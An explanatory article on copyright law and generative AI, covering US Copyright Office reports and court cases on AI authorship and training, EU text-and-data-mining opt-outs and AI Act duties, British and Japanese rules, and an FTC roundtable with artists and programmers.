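US copyright protects works by human authors. In its second report, the US Copyright Office concluded that AI output qualifies only where a person "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). In a picture, expressive elements are what a viewer sees, such as the composition, pose and colours. Having the idea for the picture or working hard on it is not enough.

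Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* was an early test of whether AI-generated images could be copyrighted. The Office registered it in September 2022, then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual Midjourney images. The Office compared Kashtanova to a client who gives an artist general directions. A competitor could apparently reuse a single picture, but could not copy the comic page by page.

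Jason Allen applied to register the whole of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He had entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI tool. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney material from the application, but he refused. In September 2023, the Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register the work.

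In its second report, the Office explained why hundreds of prompts might not help a user claim copyright in an image. It asked an image generator for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, the clothes under its robe or a stray human hand, all of which appeared in the picture. The Office likened repeated prompting to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the tool makes each one.

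Photography is a counterexample, because a camera also records details that the photographer never chose. The usual reply is that the photographer's choice of position, lens and moment determines much of what appears. This distinction was easier to defend for Midjourney in 2022 than for later tools, which follow detailed instructions more closely and let users change one part of a picture at a time. The Office accepted that prompts might someday give users enough control to change its conclusion.

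The Copyright Office has registered at least one picture made almost entirely with AI. For *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, Kent Keirsey of the software company Invoke generated an image and then replaced parts of it about thirty-five times, each time picking a region and choosing among new versions. The Office first refused to register the picture, but did so in January 2025 after seeing a recording of the process. The registration covers only the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces. The different outcomes for Keirsey and Allen show that registration can depend heavily on records of the work and on how the applicant words the claim.

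In the best-known court case, which involved a much simpler claim, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his own AI system as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler had disclaimed any human authorship on the application, so the courts never had to decide how much human input would be enough. Allen's lawsuit, filed in federal court in Colorado in September 2024, raises that question directly. The court had apparently not ruled by early 2026.

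### Code written with an assistant

The same test applies to software. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant, in one sentence, for a program that warns a shop when stock runs low, and accepts the three hundred lines it produces without changes. On the Office's reasoning, the programmer probably has no copyright in those lines, even if they chose the idea and tested the program.

If Ben had written two hundred lines himself and asked the assistant to extend them, he would keep copyright in whatever original expression of his was still recognisable in the result. He could also claim changes he made afterwards, and perhaps an original arrangement of generated modules. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of the Office's position, protection remains available where AI serves as an assistive tool.

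Applicants for copyright registration must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. This is harder with code than with a comic book. A programmer may type half a line, accept an AI tool's suggestion for the rest and later rewrite the middle, and an ordinary version history would record all of it under the programmer's name.

The result also matters for open-source licences. A copyleft licence works because people need the copyright owner's permission to copy the code. If nobody owns the copyright in the generated part of a program, a competitor could copy that part and ignore the licence. Ben could still keep the code secret or limit its use by contract. If the assistant had reproduced somebody else's function, the original programmer's copyright in it would remain, and prompting for it would not give Ben any rights to it.

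### The training report, factor by factor

The third report deals mainly with fair use, which the developer has to prove. The statute lists four factors, which judges weigh together.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the copying. The Office relied heavily on *Warhol*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a picture of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. Warhol's foundation later licensed the picture to a magazine, and the Court held that this factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph could have served much the same purpose. The Office concluded that in AI cases a judge should consider what the finished model is for, as well as what happens during training.

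According to the U.S. Copyright Office, training a general model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". A model trained for research, or to detect abusive posts, has the best case for fair use. A model given extra training on a popular animated series to draw its characters has one of the worst. A model trained on one type of work to make more of that type for the same audience is "at best, modestly transformative". The Office's example was music, but a generator trained on illustrations and sold for illustration would seem to be in a similar position. Effective filters can improve a developer's case, because a tool that does not reproduce protected work is less able to replace it.

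The Office rejected developers' argument that training is "non-expressive", meaning that a model extracts statistics and makes no use of a work's creative content. It observed that developers often choose attractive pictures because these lead to attractive output, when they could have trained on footage from street-view cars and security cameras. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, since a student cannot copy every book in a library and claim fair use on the grounds that the purpose was to learn.

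A commercial purpose counts against the developer under the first fair use factor. The Office would look at who benefits, so a company could not avoid the problem by paying a non-profit group to assemble its training data. Knowingly using pirated copies should also weigh against fair use, but would not settle the matter.

The second factor is the nature of the work. Novels and paintings get stronger protection than functional works such as computer code, so this factor helps the maker of a coding assistant more than the maker of an image generator. Whether a work was already public also matters, but less.

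The third fair use factor, the amount copied, tends to weigh against developers because they usually copy whole works, but the Office accepted that some kinds of training may need them. It also considered how much protected material reaches the public, so a developer with effective safeguards against copied output should have a stronger case on this factor too.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. The Office considered three kinds of harm. People might use a tool's copy instead of buying the original, and owners might lose licence fees that developers would otherwise have paid. The third kind, market dilution, is more controversial. An illustrator who sells watercolours of foxes may lose work to an image generator that produces thousands of fox pictures a day, even if none of them copies hers. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but thought the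 harm should count, because the statute refers to any effect on the market.

However, copyright normally does not stop a rival from painting different foxes. The Office answered that the competing pictures come from a machine whose developer copied the illustrator's work to build it. That is a reasonable link to copyright, but a court would still need evidence that generated pictures, rather than changing fashions or a weak economy, had reduced the illustrator's sales.

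The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not. Commercial training on vast numbers of works to make competing content, especially with illegally obtained copies, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". A coding assistant might fare better under the Office's approach than an image generator, because code is functional and open-source authors who give their code away have few sales to lose. Those authors do set license conditions, however, and it is unclear how the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, should account for missing credit.

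### Paying for training data

The Office preferred voluntary licences, which developers and copyright owners negotiate themselves. News publishers, stock-photo agencies and others had begun selling them. The Office thought licensing was practical in some fields but uncertain in others, particularly where the owners are numerous and hard to find. The availability of licences also affects the fair use analysis, because copying without one does more harm under the fourth factor where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and cannot damage such a market where licensing is impossible.

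Collective licensing could make it easier to license works from many separate copyright owners. One organisation grants a licence on behalf of thousands of members and divides the fees among them, as songwriters' societies have done for decades. Competitors who agree on a common price risk violating antitrust law, so the Office wanted guidance from the Justice Department.

Even a working collective licensing system might not pay artists much. At a hypothetical price of one cent each, Stability AI's two billion training pictures would cost $20 million, and an illustrator with five hundred pictures in the set would receive $5. At ten cents each, the developer would pay $200 million and the illustrator would receive $50. These figures suggest that developers using training sets of this size would struggle to pay fees large enough to support an artist's career.

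The Office recommended that, for now, the government not intervene in the licensing market. It advised against a compulsory licence, under which the government would set the terms and owners could not refuse. It also opposed a general rule letting developers use any work unless its owner opts out, because copyright ordinarily requires consent first. If the market failed for a particular type of work, the Office would consider extended collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses works by non-members as well as members, unless the non-members opt out.

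### The dismissal of the Register

The Office released the training report on 9 May 2025. President Trump had dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, the day before, and on 10 May the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Office. Some Democrats in Congress linked Perlmutter's dismissal to the report. The timing makes that plausible, but Hayden's dismissal came before the report's release, and nobody has proved the motive.

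Perlmutter sued that month. By statute the Librarian appoints the Register, and Perlmutter argued that the president could neither remove her himself nor install Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, as acting Librarian to remove her. A trial judge refused to reinstate her during the case. A divided appeals court in Washington reinstated her in September 2025, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend that order, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported.

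The order is temporary, and no court has issued a final ruling on whether the dismissal was lawful. In October 2026 the administration again urged the appeals court to let it remove Perlmutter while the suit continues. It argued that a Supreme Court ruling protecting Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook did not help Perlmutter's case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

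The training report was still a pre-publication version on the Office's website in February 2026. In May 2025 the Office had promised a final text "in the near future" and expected no substantive changes, but in a later notice it promised one only "in the future". Because the report isn't final, AI companies have another reason to argue that courts should give its analysis little weight.

### The report and the courts

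In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on the use of books to train language models, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both thought that training a general language model was highly transformative, but they disagreed with each other and with the Office on much else.

| Issue | Copyright Office | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
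|---|---|---|---|
| A flood of competing works | Counts as market harm | Does not count | Counts, and could often decide a case |
| Lost fees for training licences | Count where a market exists or is likely | Do not count | Do not count |
| Pirated copies | Weigh against fair use | Keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use | Relevant, but not decisive |

Alsup compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well", PYMNTS reported. The Office had rejected a similar comparison to human learning a month earlier. Chhabria found Alsup's comparison inapt because schoolchildren cannot produce competing books as quickly as generative AI can, and he wrote that unlicensed training would often be illegal. Meta won because the authors suing it had presented almost no evidence of market dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University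 of Utah, attributed the outcome to "poor lawyering".

No appeals court reviewed either ruling on fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, mainly because of the pirated library. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Ross Intelligence had trained its legal search tool on material derived from Thomson Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of points in court decisions. The court held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that Ross's use was not fair.

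*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the copyright owners' group Copyright Alliance, argues that the reasoning reaches well beyond Ross. There is reason for more caution, because the court treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and Ross was building a direct rival to the service whose material it had used. Its tool found court decisions and did not write new text. The ruling fits the Office's view that copying for a competing product has a weak claim to fair use, but it does not decide how to treat a general model with thousands of uses.

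The holding on headnotes could matter for code. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Programmers often face that situation. If courts apply merger narrowly, more short functions could qualify for protection, and the makers of coding assistants would have to rely more on fair use.

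Further rulings may come soon. Judge Eumi Lee heard the music publishers' case against Anthropic on 21 October and seemed open to treating some "mash-up" lyrics as fair use, but at a second hearing nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. In New York, authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over ChatGPT. The last written arguments on whether to decide that case without a trial were due on 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that a strong market for training licences already exists. Both San Francisco judges refused to count harm to that market.

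### The suits against image generators

The leading US suits over image generators concern DALL-E's rivals. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023, and in August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main infringement claims go ahead. The tracker *LLM / Copyright* listed a trial for 8 September 2026, but no verdict has been reported. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and the court later combined their case with a similar one from Warner Bros. Midjourney has asked the court to narrow the suit, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied in August that the decision does not protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright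 Case*. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that Midjourney has also demanded details of the studios' own use of AI. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). The studios can then search the training data for their own films instead of inferring from the output what Midjourney copied.

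## Copyright rules in the European Union, Britain and Japan

The European Union, Britain and Japan have different rules on whether a company may train a coding or image model on published work without permission. The EU generally allows this unless the copyright owner has opted out. Britain requires a licence if the company copies the work there to train a commercial model. Japan usually requires no permission, and an owner cannot prevent training just by objecting. US courts decide case by case whether training is fair use.

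Copyright law is mostly territorial, so each country's rules cover copying within its own borders. A developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another. Much of the argument in Europe is over what the second country can do about that.

### The EU exception for text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets universities and other research organisations copy works for this purpose, and copyright owners cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone else do so, including companies, and it covers software as well as text and pictures. A company that relies on Article 4 must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have opted out by reserving the right to mine it. For work published online, the directive gives machine-readable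 notices as an example of how to opt out.

The directive is older than DALL-E and GitHub Copilot. Some copyright owners argue that training a generative tool goes beyond looking for patterns, because the tool's output competes with the works it learned from. Developers reply that training does consist of finding patterns. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives the developers some support. It requires them to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if the exception did not cover training at all.

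The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on the point, but one of its advocates general, who advise the Court before it decides, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026 in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he discussed them anyway. He found that training involves copying works and saw no reason to narrow the exception under the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner.

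The opinion therefore favours developers on training. The Court does not have to follow it, and might not discuss training if it agrees that the questions are hypothetical. The opinion is less favourable to Google on output, since the company could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

A regional court in Munich has been harder on developers. In 2026 it ruled against Suno, an American company whose tool generates songs, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that the court found Suno did not have lawful access to the songs because it had got round YouTube's download restrictions. The court also held that the model contained copies of songs that users could extract. It compared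 the model to an MP3 file, which stores a recording in a compressed and slightly inaccurate form. The same reasoning could apply to an image generator that returns a photograph from its training data.

### Article 53 of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has placed two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these include text-to-image models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. OpenAI has these duties for its own models, but a start-up that builds a drawing app on one of those models normally does not.

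The first duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, this applies wherever the training took place, so that providers cannot gain an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad. The second duty is to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

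The European Commission's template for summarizing AI training data requires providers to list the websites that supplied the most data (Pinsent Masons, 2025). It asks for less detail about licensed material, according to Slaughter and May, and providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 (WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

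Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), three lawyers at the firm William Fry, described the result in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". An illustrator can learn that a developer took a lot of material from a large picture-sharing site, but not whether that material included her own paintings, which she would need to prove in court. Developers, however, worry that a detailed list could show rivals how they built a model. The Decoder reported that Google has complained about demands to disclose trade secrets.

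### The code of practice and its signatories

A company can show that it meets its Article 53 duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, set out what a signatory promises to do about copyright:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it;
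- keep its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, from getting round paywalls or visiting sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what crawlers may collect, and other opt-out signals that have become standard or widely accepted;
- take proportionate technical steps to stop its models from reproducing training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in its terms;
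- give copyright owners a contact point and deal with their complaints.

Signing the code does not make training lawful, and the chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with EU copyright law. The opt-out commitment covers crawlers that the signatory runs or has someone run on its behalf, but not collections that others have already gathered. Copyright law still applies to those collections, but the code adds nothing to it. This gap is large because image generators have relied heavily on such collections, including LAION's.

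The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its copyright duties. Midjourney and Stability AI, the main defendants in the American suits over image generators, are not on the list.

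Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code creates legal uncertainties and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Google signed, but objected to requirements that it thought went beyond existing copyright law. The copyright chapter became stricter as the experts revised it. William Fry pointed out that earlier drafts required only "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites, while the final text requires signatories to exclude them.

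### Opting out a code repository and a portfolio site

Ana, the programmer from the earlier example, keeps her price-rounding function in a public repository on GitHub under the MIT licence. Suppose she wants to stop AI companies from training on it. She cannot use robots.txt, because GitHub controls that file for the whole website. She could add a notice to her project reserving the right to text and data mining. That might be a valid opt-out under the directive, but the code of practice requires a signatory's crawler to look for it only if it follows a recognised standard or a widely accepted protocol. If GitHub supplied repositories for training from its own servers, no crawler would visit her page.

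Opting out might also achieve very little because Ana's code is under the MIT licence. A company could no longer rely on the mining exception, but it could fall back on the licence, and a training set that keeps her files intact also keeps the notice the licence requires. To refuse training altogether, she would need a licence that forbids it. Such a licence would not count as open source under the standard definition, which does not allow restrictions on what people use the code for. Anyone who already had a copy could carry on using it under the old terms.

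The illustrator who paints foxes is better off running her portfolio site on her own domain. She can then ask OpenAI to keep its crawler off the whole site by adding two lines to the site's robots.txt file, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". OpenAI has promised to comply with such requests. She needs an entry for each company's crawler, so the code requires signatories to publish information about theirs. Blocking every crawler would be simpler, but it would also keep out search engines, so customers might no longer find her. The code encourages, but does not require, companies that run search engines to make sure that an AI opt-out does not harm a site's place in search results.

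If a client or fan posts an artist's painting on another website, that site's robots.txt file applies, not the one on her own site. She could embed an opt-out notice in the image file, but many websites remove such data when they resize pictures. Several formats for opt-out notices compete, and ActuIA reported that none had prevailed by 2026.

A ban on automated collection written in plain language in a website's terms of use may not be legally effective. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency whose terms included such a ban. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, partly because the ban was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Language models can now read terms of use, so a court might reach a different result for a more recent copy.

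French royalty-collecting societies, including SACEM, which represents songwriters, dispute that the opt-out system works. It puts most of the burden on artists, who have to find the right format and apply it everywhere their work appears. Technology companies don't want the Commission to solve this by imposing particular tools. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, written for a project of the trade group CCIA, warned that mandatory opt-out mechanisms would be ineffective and expensive, and argued for international standards instead.

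Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, defended the EU's approach as a compromise between requiring a licence for every item and letting companies mine everything, but thought it needs standardised, machine-readable notices to work. Meta paid for the research, so the preference for an opt-out over compulsory licensing is unsurprising, but both sides seem to agree that the lack of a common standard is a problem. The Commission consulted on AI and other copyright questions from 29 September to 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

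### The AI Office's enforcement powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026. EU legislators kept this date when they agreed to amend the AI Act, even though the industry had asked for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WilmerHale noted that the Commission will not check training data work by work, but can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientific experts.

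On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests are not findings of a breach, and the Office does not appear to have fined anyone over copyright as of early December. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, recommended that providers make sure their copyright policies and training summaries are complete and consistent with each other.

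### Getty Images v. Stability AI

British law also has an exception for data mining, but only for non-commercial research. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, therefore seemed to have a strong case when it sued Stability AI in London in 2023. Stability admitted that it had trained Stable Diffusion on at least some of Getty's pictures, and that a LAION collection contained about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures. But Getty dropped its main claim near the end of the trial in June 2025, because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Getty also dropped its claim about infringing output, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples.

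Getty was left with a claim for secondary infringement. British law bars people from importing or distributing an "article" that they know or have reason to believe is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can count if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy. In the High Court case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an article need not be a physical object, so a model that people download could be one. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, and both sides accepted that the weights did not store Getty's photographs.

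Smith contrasted the weights with a memory chip that an earlier case had treated as an infringing copy while it briefly held a copy of a work. The weights had been affected by the pictures during training but had never held them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over imitations of its watermarks that sometimes appeared in pictures made by early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The Munich judgment against Suno rested on different evidence from this ruling. GEMA persuaded the Munich court that Suno's model could reproduce its songs, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. The Freelance, a publication for journalists, therefore overstated the conflict when it described the Munich judgment as a direct contradiction. A photographer who could show that a model had memorised a particular image might do better in a British court than Getty did.

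In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). She also wanted the court's order to record that Getty had abandoned its training claim, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. The appeal went before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*), and no judgment seems to have followed yet.

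Even if Getty wins, the result may not affect many popular tools. People in Britain have downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and Smith would have treated those downloads as imports. But Getty accepted that using Stability's online service imports nothing, because the model stays on servers abroad. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT's image generator are also online services, so Getty's argument would not apply to them where their models run outside Britain. Meanwhile, Gould (2026) reported in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that Getty had announced an agreement in June 2026 to license its pictures to OpenAI for display.

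### The British government's change of position

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on changing copyright law. It offered four options: do nothing, strengthen copyright, introduce a broad exception for data mining, or introduce an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. The government preferred the last. The consultation received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026), and Birketts described overwhelming support for licensing. The creative industries argued that an opt-out would be unfair and impractical (Stevens & Bolton, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

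On 18 March 2026 the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, in which it withdrew its preference for an opt-out and adopted none of the other options. A company that copies protected work in Britain for commercial training still needs a licence (Simmons & Simmons, *A masterclass in can-kicking*, 2026). The government has said it will not reform the law until it is confident that the changes would meet its objectives for the economy and citizens.

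Developers dislike the current position. Google has argued that British copyright law "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the country's AI sector, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Copyright Law news* page. The UK government accepted in its impact assessment that the law may limit growth, but considered the effect uncertain. Artists also have reason to be dissatisfied, because the Getty case suggests that a developer can avoid the licence requirement by training abroad. The rule may therefore drive training out of the country without producing many licence fees.

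A week before the government's report, the House of Lords recommended a licensing-first approach, no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, and compulsory disclosure of training content, HSF Kramer reported. Disclosure would at least help British copyright owners find out whether a foreign developer had used their work. For now, the government plans only to gather more information on transparency, licensing and enforcement, according to Osborne Clarke.

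### Japan's Article 30-4

Japan introduced an exception for data analysis in 2009, and Ueno, a copyright scholar, calls it the first country to do so. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has contained the current, broader version since 2019. It lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings that the work expresses. A company that copies a manga to calculate a model's weights generally does not enjoy it in this sense, as a reader would, even if the company hopes to profit from the model. The exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests.

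In 2024 a panel of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs interpreted these rules in its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright". Under this guidance, which does not bind the courts, the exception does not apply if a developer also intends to let people enjoy the original expression. A company that trains a general image generator on millions of pictures would normally qualify, but it would not qualify if it then trained the model further on one artist's manga to reproduce her drawings. Training a model to imitate only her style is harder to judge, and Ueno lists training aimed at particular creators among the contested cases.

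The other contested case concerns databases. If a publisher sells a collection of articles for data analysis, a developer that copies it without paying deprives the publisher of a sale, which may count as unreasonable prejudice. Under the guidance, the same may apply if a site blocks AI crawlers and there are signs that its owner plans to sell the material for analysis. Otherwise, an owner's stated objection to AI training is not enough to prevent it. The illustrator's robots.txt file would therefore carry less legal weight in Japan than in the EU, and Ana's note in her repository would probably carry none.

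Artists can object that Japanese law gives them neither payment nor a reliable way to refuse training on their work. Developers have more freedom than in Europe, but they must judge for themselves when training becomes unreasonably harmful.

### The response to anime-style output

Japanese law is lenient towards training AI on copyrighted works, but a generated picture can still infringe copyright if it is similar to an existing work and derives from it. In spring 2025 many people used ChatGPT's new image generator to redraw photographs in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. In April of that year a senior education ministry official told a parliamentary committee that similarity of style alone is not infringement, but that a picture too close to a particular work could infringe.

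Japan's government took a firmer line on Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI released on 30 September 2025, because users were making videos with recognisable anime characters. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). OpenAI had expected owners to opt out if they did not want their characters used. Digital minister Masaaki Taira said the government wanted OpenAI to get permission first, and wanted owners to be able to receive payment and request deletion, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The government was therefore asking for stricter treatment of characters in videos than Japanese law requires for training.

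The request had little legal force. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker from the governing party, suggested that the government could use Article 16 of the new AI Promotion Act if the violations continued, The Decoder reported. That article allows the government to investigate and consider countermeasures, but the Act provides no penalties, according to heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*.

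Later that October, CODA, an anti-piracy association whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission. It argued that when a tool produces close copies of particular works, the copying during training may be infringement, and that letting owners opt out later does not excuse it. The official guidance on a second, "enjoyment" purpose partly supports this argument. To succeed in court, a copyright owner would have to show that OpenAI intended the model to reproduce the original expression, not merely that it failed to prevent this.

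## Artists' and programmers' work as a regulatory concern

An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator can sue for copyright infringement only if someone copied her pictures. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered whether competition and consumer law might help artists and programmers where copyright does not. It heard from both groups, published a report and proposed a legal theory, but it does not appear to have brought a case on that theory against the maker of a coding or image tool.

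### The October 2023 roundtable

The FTC held a public online discussion on 4 October 2023, just after Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike that was partly about AI. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said it wanted to hear directly from creators about their "work and livelihood" (Khan (2023), in *Remarks of Chair Khan*). The twelve speakers included the illustrators Karla Ortiz and Steven Zapata. Ortiz was already one of the artists suing the makers of image generators. A novelist, a screenwriter, a magazine editor and an official of the Authors Guild spoke for writers. The others represented actors, voice actors, musicians, fashion models and programmers.

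Consent was the most common complaint. Zapata said illustrators have to put their work online to find clients, which exposes it to anyone collecting training data. Many also sign contracts that give a studio all rights in their pictures, so the studio could train a model on decades of an artist's work without asking. OpenAI let artists ask it to exclude their pictures from future training, but Zapata called the process for DALL-E 3 inefficient because artists had to submit works one by one. Ortiz pointed out that artists could not know which works to list while the training data was secret.

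Zapata said that early payment schemes, such as the contributor fund at the stock-photo company Shutterstock, paid artists fractions of a penny per picture. He wanted AI companies to pay affected artists a fee for every image generated. Ortiz said that people had typed her name into image generators thousands of times to get pictures that looked like hers, and that she had received no credit or payment. Zapata also worried that a client who searches for an artist's name might find a free copycat model and never contact the artist.

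The most specific accounts of lost work came from other fields. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild described a marketing writer who had lost three-quarters of their work when clients switched to AI. Tim Friedlander, who represents voice actors, said that a company had let an actor in New York go because it had enough recordings to synthesize the actor's voice. Ortiz said that image generators were "already replacing us", but the FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023) gives no figure for illustrators. Several of these accounts were second-hand, and all came from people with a stake in the outcome. This makes them poor evidence of how often creators were losing work, though they are good evidence of what creators feared.

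Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity that had urged programmers to leave GitHub, spoke for programmers. In his statement, printed in its *Policy Fellow to speak on FTC roundtable* (2023), he repeated the charity's complaint that large technology companies leave their own code out of training, and added that they hide the worst copying by filtering it out of the results. He did not mention lost jobs. He argued that payment alone would not satisfy many open-source authors, because what they ask in return for their code is that others share improvements to it. He wanted the public to see the training data, along with the source code of the software that trains the models and filters their output.

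The screenwriters' union had already won some protection in its new contract. AI cannot receive credit as a writer, and studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers and cannot require writers to use AI tools. John August, who had helped negotiate the contract, reminded the FTC that most writers and artists have no union. Even with one, freelance illustrators could not strike against OpenAI, because they do not work for it.

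The speakers included no AI companies or economists. Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, said that the FTC should have heard from "many different sources & voices" before publishing a report on the creative economy, and Chris Sprigman of New York University called the report unbalanced, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The criticism seems fair. The agency could reasonably begin with people who said they were being harmed, but it needed other witnesses to judge whether the tools brought benefits that outweighed the harm.

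### The staff report and the comment to the Copyright Office

The FTC published the staff report in December 2023 after its commissioners voted to release it. The report concluded that many of the concerns lay outside the agency's jurisdiction, but that "targeted enforcement" could still protect people in creative industries from unfair competition and deception. It made no finding against any company. It listed questions for further research, including whether developers can remove an artist's work from a finished model and whether unpaid use of creative work would discourage people from investing in more of it.

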